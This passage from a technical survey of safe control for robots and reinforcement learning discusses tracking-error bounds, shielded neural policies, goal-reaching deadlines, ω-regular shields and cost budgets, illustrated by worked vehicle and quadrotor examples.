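The computation uses a grid, so ten variables would normally be far too many. They were manageable here because the quadrotor's equations near hover split into three independent parts with at most four variables each.

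This guarantee requires extra space around the machine. With a bound of 0.9 metres on each side, the planner can't send the quadrotor through a gap narrower than 1.8 metres. The machine also has to detect obstacles from further away, at a distance of at least the bound plus the planner's longest step. In the third simulation, no fixed bound existed because the possible error kept growing with the length of the plan, so the bound had to grow too. It was more than twice the largest error that occurred. Using the small early bounds for the first part of each plan, instead of the largest one throughout, shortened the flight from 14.6 to 13.4 seconds.

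The guarantee covers every run, however long, if the game has a fixed bound. It assumes perfect sensing and a full model that perfectly represents the machine and the limits on the wind. REVEL makes the same kinds of assumptions about its worst-case model.

The two approaches measure tracking error differently. In the cascade theorem, a pitch error reduces the guaranteed probability even in the middle of an empty room, because any difference between the models counts. A tracking-error bound matters only near an obstacle. The bound also works for a machine without noise, where the cascade theorem gives no guarantee. But it requires every disturbance to be bounded, so it can't handle Gaussian gusts, for which the cascade theorem can still give a probability.

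A learned policy could in principle replace the planner in FaSTrack, since the bound holds for any planner that respects the simplified model's limits. The policy would have to steer a virtual copy of the simplified model, which the real machine follows. If the policy was trained with obstacles enlarged by the bound and kept the virtual copy safe with probability 1 − δ, the real machine would be safe with at least that probability. Finding a useful bound is difficult. Commanding a quadrotor's pitch amounts to commanding its acceleration, so the reduced model of Rabiei and colleagues most resembles the third pair in the table, which has no fixed bound.

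### Margins that vary or come from data

A fixed margin is wasteful when the machine is tracking well. Wang and colleagues describe a construction called backstepping, which makes the margin depend on the current error. Let l be the distance to the nearest obstacle and v the difference between the machine's actual velocity and the one the simplified controller wants. The machine is in the safe set if

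l − v²/(2μ) ≥ 0,

where μ is a positive constant. With μ = 0.5, for example, the velocity may be off by 1 metre per second at a distance of 1 metre, but only by 0.2 at a distance of 4 centimetres. The proof assumes that the machine can apply unlimited force, so hard limits on its motors can invalidate it.

Arguments of this kind usually require the tracking error to shrink at all times. *Safety-Critical Control via Recurrent Tracking Functions* (Liu and Mallada, 2025) keeps the safety guarantee for the full machine even if the error grows for a while, as long as it recovers within a finite time.

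Other methods learn the margin. *Learning for Layered Safety-Critical Control with Predictive Control Barrier Functions* (2024) simulates the full machine forward in time and looks for the smallest extra margin that keeps it safe over the simulated horizon. This search can be too slow to run in real time, so a learned function supplies the margin instead. The method guided a hopping robot through cluttered environments. *Certified Hierarchical Planning and Tracking* (2026) learns the tracking controller and its error bound together, using a mathematical condition sufficient to prove the bound. *Safe-Ballbot* has the same structure as FaSTrack but sets its margin from tests. That avoids hours of computation, but an error larger than any in the tests could still make the robot hit an obstacle.

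## Goals, cost limits and other properties beyond avoiding unsafe states

A guarded lift keeps the shield's proof that the agent never enters an unsafe state, whatever network is combined with the shield. But engineers usually also want a controller to reach its destination, keep its costs down and behave in a way that people can understand. The lifted policy may do none of these things, even if the shield does them all.

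### A vehicle that never arrives

Suppose the vehicle must come within 2 of the wall. The shield a = 0.5(d − 1.4) achieves this within four steps from anywhere in its invariant, even in the worst case. A network is then added to the shield and proposes a = 0 at d = 4. The next distance would be between 3.8 and 4.2, which is inside the invariant from 1 to 5, so the monitor accepts the action. Without disturbance, the vehicle stays at 4 and the network proposes 0 at every step, so the vehicle never comes within 2 of the wall. If the disturbance were random and the network proposed 0 everywhere, the vehicle would eventually drift close enough by chance, after about 300 steps on average.

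The invariance property still holds after lifting because the monitor can enforce it one step at a time. This does not work for goal-reaching. No single idle step breaks the requirement, since the vehicle could still drive to the wall after any number of them.

Letting the shield act now and then doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the shield and the network take turns, and the network always reverses by 1. Starting from 4, the vehicle goes to 2.7, 3.7, 2.55, 3.55 and so on, and never gets closer than 2.4. The monitor accepts every reversal. The shield's guarantee of arrival depends on up to four shield actions in a row, but the network interrupts after each one.

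### Deadlines and tests of progress

The simplest remedy is a deadline for the network. If the vehicle hasn't reached the goal after 16 steps, for example, the shield acts alone from then on and gets it there by step 20. The shield must be able to reach the goal from every state in the invariant, not only the initial states, because the network may leave the vehicle anywhere in it.

A monitor can also enforce the deadline more flexibly. In the worst case, the shield needs one step to arrive from distances up to 2.2, two steps from up to 2.6, three from up to 3.4 and four from up to 5. The monitor accepts an action only if the shield could still arrive in the time left after it. For example, an action taken at d = 3 with three steps left leaves two steps, so the next distance must be at most 2.6. The network therefore has to drive forward by at least 0.6, and the invariant still limits the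 move to at most 1.8. With a clock in the state, the deadline is a safety property, so the usual proof for a guarded lift applies.

Without a deadline, the monitor can instead require every action to reduce the number of steps the shield would need. At d = 4, the network would then have to drive forward by at least 0.8. The vehicle would arrive within four steps, but the network could never wait, even if waiting would earn more reward.

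Malaniya, Bolychev and Osinenko (2026), in *A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees*, allow the network a limited number of actions that make no progress. Their method, CALF-Wrapper, combines a trained network with a fallback controller that is known to reach the goal. It measures progress with the network's critic, a function v̂ learned during training that estimates the future reward from each state. CALF-Wrapper stores a reference value v†, which starts at the critic's value for the initial state. Outside the goal, the network acts at time t if

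v̂(s) ≥ v† + ν, or otherwise with probability ρ_t.

In all other cases the fallback acts. Whenever the critic's value passes the test, it becomes the new reference value.

The proof limits how often the network can act. Each pass raises the reference value by at least ν, and the critic has an upper limit. If the critic starts at −10, can't exceed 0 and ν is 0.5, the network can pass at most 20 times. The probabilities ρ_t must have a finite sum, so the network also acts only finitely often by chance. Eventually the fallback acts alone, and it reaches the goal from wherever the network has left the system. The argument holds even if the critic is very inaccurate, as long as it has an upper limit.

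A second theorem bounds the arrival time, using the fact that a few network actions can't interrupt every long stretch of fallback control. For example, if the vehicle's network had only five actions left, at least one of the next six four-step blocks would contain no network action, so the vehicle would arrive within those 24 steps.

The main theorem guarantees only that the distance to the goal eventually shrinks to zero. In the implementation, ρ_t starts at a chosen value and is multiplied by λ at each step. If it starts at 1 and λ is 0.999, the network still acts with a probability of at least about 82% after 200 steps. The guarantee then concerns behavior long after a typical training episode has ended. Malaniya and colleagues acknowledge that with such settings, the wrapper behaves almost like the network alone over a finite run.

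The theorem requires a fallback that succeeds with probability 1, although it appears to allow failure with some probability ε. It assumes a success probability of at least 1 − ε from every state. A failed run would have to pass through states from which success is very unlikely, and the assumption excludes those states. The theorem therefore doesn't cover a controller that fails in 5% of runs.

CALF-Wrapper doesn't prevent constraint violations. An engineer who needs the agent to reach the goal and avoid violations could let the network act only when it passes both CALF-Wrapper's test and REVEL's monitor. The shield would then have to reach the goal from every state in its invariant, as the vehicle's shield does.

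### Shields for repeated visits

Some tasks never end. A delivery robot may have to return to its charging station again and again, which is one of the ω-regular requirements that the shields of *Follow the STARs* enforce. These shields modify a policy's actions. The method starts from a finite graph of the possible transitions and computes a template with three sorts of rules:

- The agent must never take certain actions.
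- It may take certain other actions only finitely often.
- If it visits certain states infinitely often, it must also take one of a given group of actions infinitely often.

Any policy that follows the template satisfies the requirement from every state where this is possible at all.

The shield enforces the third rule with a counter. Suppose the robot's policy at a junction turns towards the charger with probability 0.1 and drives on with probability 0.9. Each time the robot passes the junction without turning, the counter goes up by one. The shield multiplies the count by an enforcement parameter γ, adds the result to the weight of turning, and rescales the weights so they sum to 1. With γ = 0.1, the probability of turning reaches one half after eight missed turns. The shield also removes any action whose probability falls to a threshold θ or below. With θ = 0.05, the robot has to turn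 after 170 missed turns, or after 17 if γ is 1. Once it turns, the counter returns to zero.

The guarantee has two versions. One treats all randomness as an adversary and holds on every run. The other holds with probability 1 and assumes that every possible transition eventually happens if the agent gives it enough chances. Both versions need the correct graph of possible transitions, but not their probabilities. A worst-case model like REVEL's can safely include transitions that never happen, because these only make a safety proof more cautious. But in the probability-1 version, including a transition into the goal that never happens could make the proof wrong, because the agent might wait for it forever. *Follow the STARs* lists as future work the challenge of finding abstractions that are sound for both avoiding danger and reaching goals.

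Enforcing the requirement has little effect on reward because a requirement without a deadline is weak. If it can be met from every state, a suitable choice of γ and θ keeps the discounted reward as close as desired to that of the original policy. Discounting gives late rewards almost no weight, so the shield can change the policy very little at first and enforce the visits later. Average reward weights early and late steps equally, and the corresponding theorem also requires that the agent can reach any state from any other.

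In tests on 383 random grids, a robot collected rewards in one area and had to keep visiting another. Larger values of γ produced more visits and less reward, especially when the two areas were far apart. For a similar reward, the shield achieved many more visits than making the policy more random did. In a separate test, a simulated lunar lander had learned to touch down safely, but not necessarily on its landing pad. A safety shield would have had nothing to correct, so the test used a shield that required landing on the pad. This shield worked on a grid laid over the continuous states. The paper includes recordings of the landings but does not report a success rate.

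Whether an agent can reach its goals often depends on how the environment behaves. A robot can't keep visiting a room if someone permanently locks the door, though it can still avoid collisions. In *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning*, Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues (2025) include assumptions about the environment in the shield's specification. When the environment violates an assumption, their method repairs the specification and weakens a goal only if necessary.

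Training can also target these requirements directly. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) translates requirements that can still be met however badly a run starts into an average reward. It proves that learning converges, but the proof doesn't cover the agent's runs during training. Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026) note in *REBA* that if the agent can't fully observe its state, constructing policies for general ω-regular requirements is undecidable, so no algorithm can solve every case.

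### A lift that preserves repeated visits

The lifts above need an extra test or counter to restore a goal. *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Constrained Recurrence Objectives* constructs a lift from a smaller model so that the lift itself preserves repeated visits. Given two sets of states, F and F′, the agent should maximize the probability of visiting F infinitely often, while visiting F′ infinitely often with probability at least q. For a delivery robot, F might contain the delivery points and F′ the charging station.

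The smaller model merges maximal end components, the regions in which the agent can circulate forever. Where the agent goes inside a region doesn't affect what it can still achieve, so it only has to choose between leaving by a particular exit and staying for good. Staying leads to one of four final outcomes, depending on whether the region contains states from F, F′, both or neither. This turns the endless task into a problem of reaching the right outcome, which standard methods can solve.

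The lift then turns each decision back into actions. If the decision is to stay, the agent chooses at random among the actions that keep it in the region. Since it can get from any state there to any other, it visits every one of them infinitely often with probability 1. If the decision is to leave, the agent moves at random until it reaches the exit, then takes it.

Suppose the robot starts in a hall whose only exit leads to wing X with probability 0.9 and to wing Y with probability 0.1. Both wings have delivery points, but only X has a charger, and the robot can't leave either wing. The smaller model gives a probability of 1 for endless deliveries and 0.9 for endless recharging. The lifted policy has the same probabilities. Recharging is certain once the robot is in X, but lifting the policy can't improve the robot's chance of reaching X.

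Random movement can be slow. The paper's deterministic lift avoids it by following shortest paths, but needs one bit of memory. At a junction with deliveries on one side and the charger on the other, a policy that always makes the same choice never visits both. The bit records which set the robot visited last so that it can alternate.

Random movement takes the agent to every state in a region, including any dangerous ones. So the method can handle a limit on the risk of entering unsafe states only if the model treats them as states the agent can't leave, which keeps them out of any region that contains safe states.

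The lift also depends on finding the regions correctly. If the agent learns the model from samples, whether a region exists can depend on a rare transition. The number of samples needed for each state and action therefore grows with 1/p, where p is the smallest probability of any transition inside a region. The paper proves that this growth can't be avoided. For p = 0.001, even 1,000 samples have a 37% chance of missing such a transition.

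### Cost limits

A guarded lift can also break an expected-cost constraint that its shield meets. Suppose the vehicle uses one unit of energy for each unit of distance it drives in either direction, and is limited to an average of 4 units per 20-step run. Without disturbance, the shield never drives past d = 1.4, so it uses at most 3.6 units. Now suppose a lifted policy starts at d = 4 and drives back and forth between d = 4 and d = 3, moving a distance of 1 at each step. The monitor accepts every action, and the vehicle uses 20 units.

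The shield stays within its budget, but the lifted policy exceeds it five times over. The monitor checks which states an action can lead to, and these states record the vehicle's distance from the wall but not whether it has used 1 unit or 19, so no invariant over distances can keep the policy within budget.

The repair is to add the remaining budget to the state. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, do this with a variable z that starts at the full budget and changes at each step by the rule

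z′ = (z − l(s, a))/γ_l,

where l(s, a) is the safety cost of the action and γ_l is the discount factor for costs. With no discounting, γ_l is 1 and z is simply the unspent budget. With γ_l = 0.9, spending 1 unit out of 4 leaves 3/0.9, or 3.33, because later costs count for less and the same budget covers more of them.

The agent now chooses its actions knowing how much of its cost limit is left. In principle, the method makes the task cost infinite as soon as z falls below zero, so an optimal policy never exceeds the limit if it can avoid it. This is stricter than an expected-cost constraint because the limit applies to every run. Sootla and colleagues argue that some applications, such as landing a plane, need this strictness because a 0.99 probability of success may not be enough.

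In practice, the infinite cost has to be replaced by a large finite penalty, which brings back some of the risk. If a shortcut saves 10 units of task cost but exceeds the budget in one run out of a thousand, it is still worth taking when the total penalty for exceeding the budget is 5,000, but not when it is 20,000. As the penalty grows, the optimal values converge to those of the strict problem, but this does not guarantee that training with any particular penalty will reach those values. The agent can also exceed the budget while it is still learning. *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (2022) tries to reduce these violations by automatically adjusting the initial budget during training.

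A guarded lift can use the same variable to enforce the budget. Let the reserve R(s) be the most the shield could still spend from state s until the end of the run. The monitor accepts an action only if the action's cost plus the reserve at every possible next state is at most z. Otherwise the shield acts, and the reserve covers everything it will spend. The set of extended states with z ≥ R(s) is therefore invariant, and an agent that starts in it never overspends.

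For the vehicle without disturbance, the reserve is its distance from the point 1.4. At d = 3 with 2 units left, the reserve is 1.6. Driving forward by 1 uses 1 unit and lowers the reserve to 0.6, for a total of 1.6, so the monitor allows it. Reversing by 0.5 uses 0.5 units and raises the reserve to 2.1, for a total of 2.6, so the monitor rejects it. The network can reverse by at most 0.2, which uses the spare 0.4 units, half for the move and half for the longer way back. With a disturbance, the shield keeps making small corrections, so the reserve must also depend on the number of steps left. Over an endless run without discounting, no finite reserve would be enough.

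The reserve resembles the minimum safety budget discussed in *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026). That paper cites earlier work that learns the minimum budget from samples when each step either causes damage or doesn't. It also cites hardness results for planning under cost limits that must hold at every step of every run. Even in easy cases, tracking the budget as an extra state variable with 100 levels multiplies the number of states by 100.

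Keeping every run within the budget also keeps the average within it, but may sacrifice more reward than the average limit requires. To use the whole allowance, a monitor would have to let unlucky runs exceed the budget when lucky runs stay far enough below it to compensate. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues do this for risk by having the agent divide its violation budget among the possible next states.

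### Readable and predictable behaviour

The vehicle's shield fits on one line, and anyone can work out from it what the vehicle will do at d = 3. REVEL's later shields are longer but still readable, since five projections add at most five linear rules. The network added to them can't be read this way. Malaniya and colleagues call the networks in reinforcement learning "opaque black boxes", and a guarded lift doesn't make them any clearer. Someone has to run the network even to find out whether it or the shield will act in a given state.

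The monitor does give an observer some information, since it guarantees that the action at d = 3 lies between −1 and 1.8. But that range includes reversing at full power and driving forward faster than the shield ever would from there. The monitor also doesn't preserve the shield's smoothness. Moving the vehicle by 0.1 changes the shield's action by only 0.05, but a network may drive forward by 1.8 at d = 3 and reverse by 1 at d = 3.01, and the monitor accepts both actions. The monitor can also add jumps itself, because at d = 2 it executes a proposal of 0.8 but replaces 0.81 with the shield's 0.3.

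Several remedies in this section make behaviour harder to predict. CALF-Wrapper and the random lift for repeated visits depend on chance. The deterministic lift depends on a memory bit, the shields for repeated visits depend on counters, and a budgeted policy depends on the cost it has already accumulated. Someone who sees only the vehicle's position can't tell what it will do next, even with a full description of the policy.

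An engineer can make the vehicle more predictable by having the monitor accept only actions close to the shield's. If they must be within 0.3 of the shield's, the vehicle at d = 3 always drives forward by between 0.5 and 1.1. People nearby can then rely on the shield's simple rule as an approximate description of the vehicle's behavior. However, the network loses most of its freedom, and the limit still doesn't guarantee that the vehicle reaches the original goal. A network that always drives 0.3 less than the shield still brings the vehicle within 2.5 of the wall, but a disturbance that keeps pushing the vehicle back can stop it from ever coming within 2.
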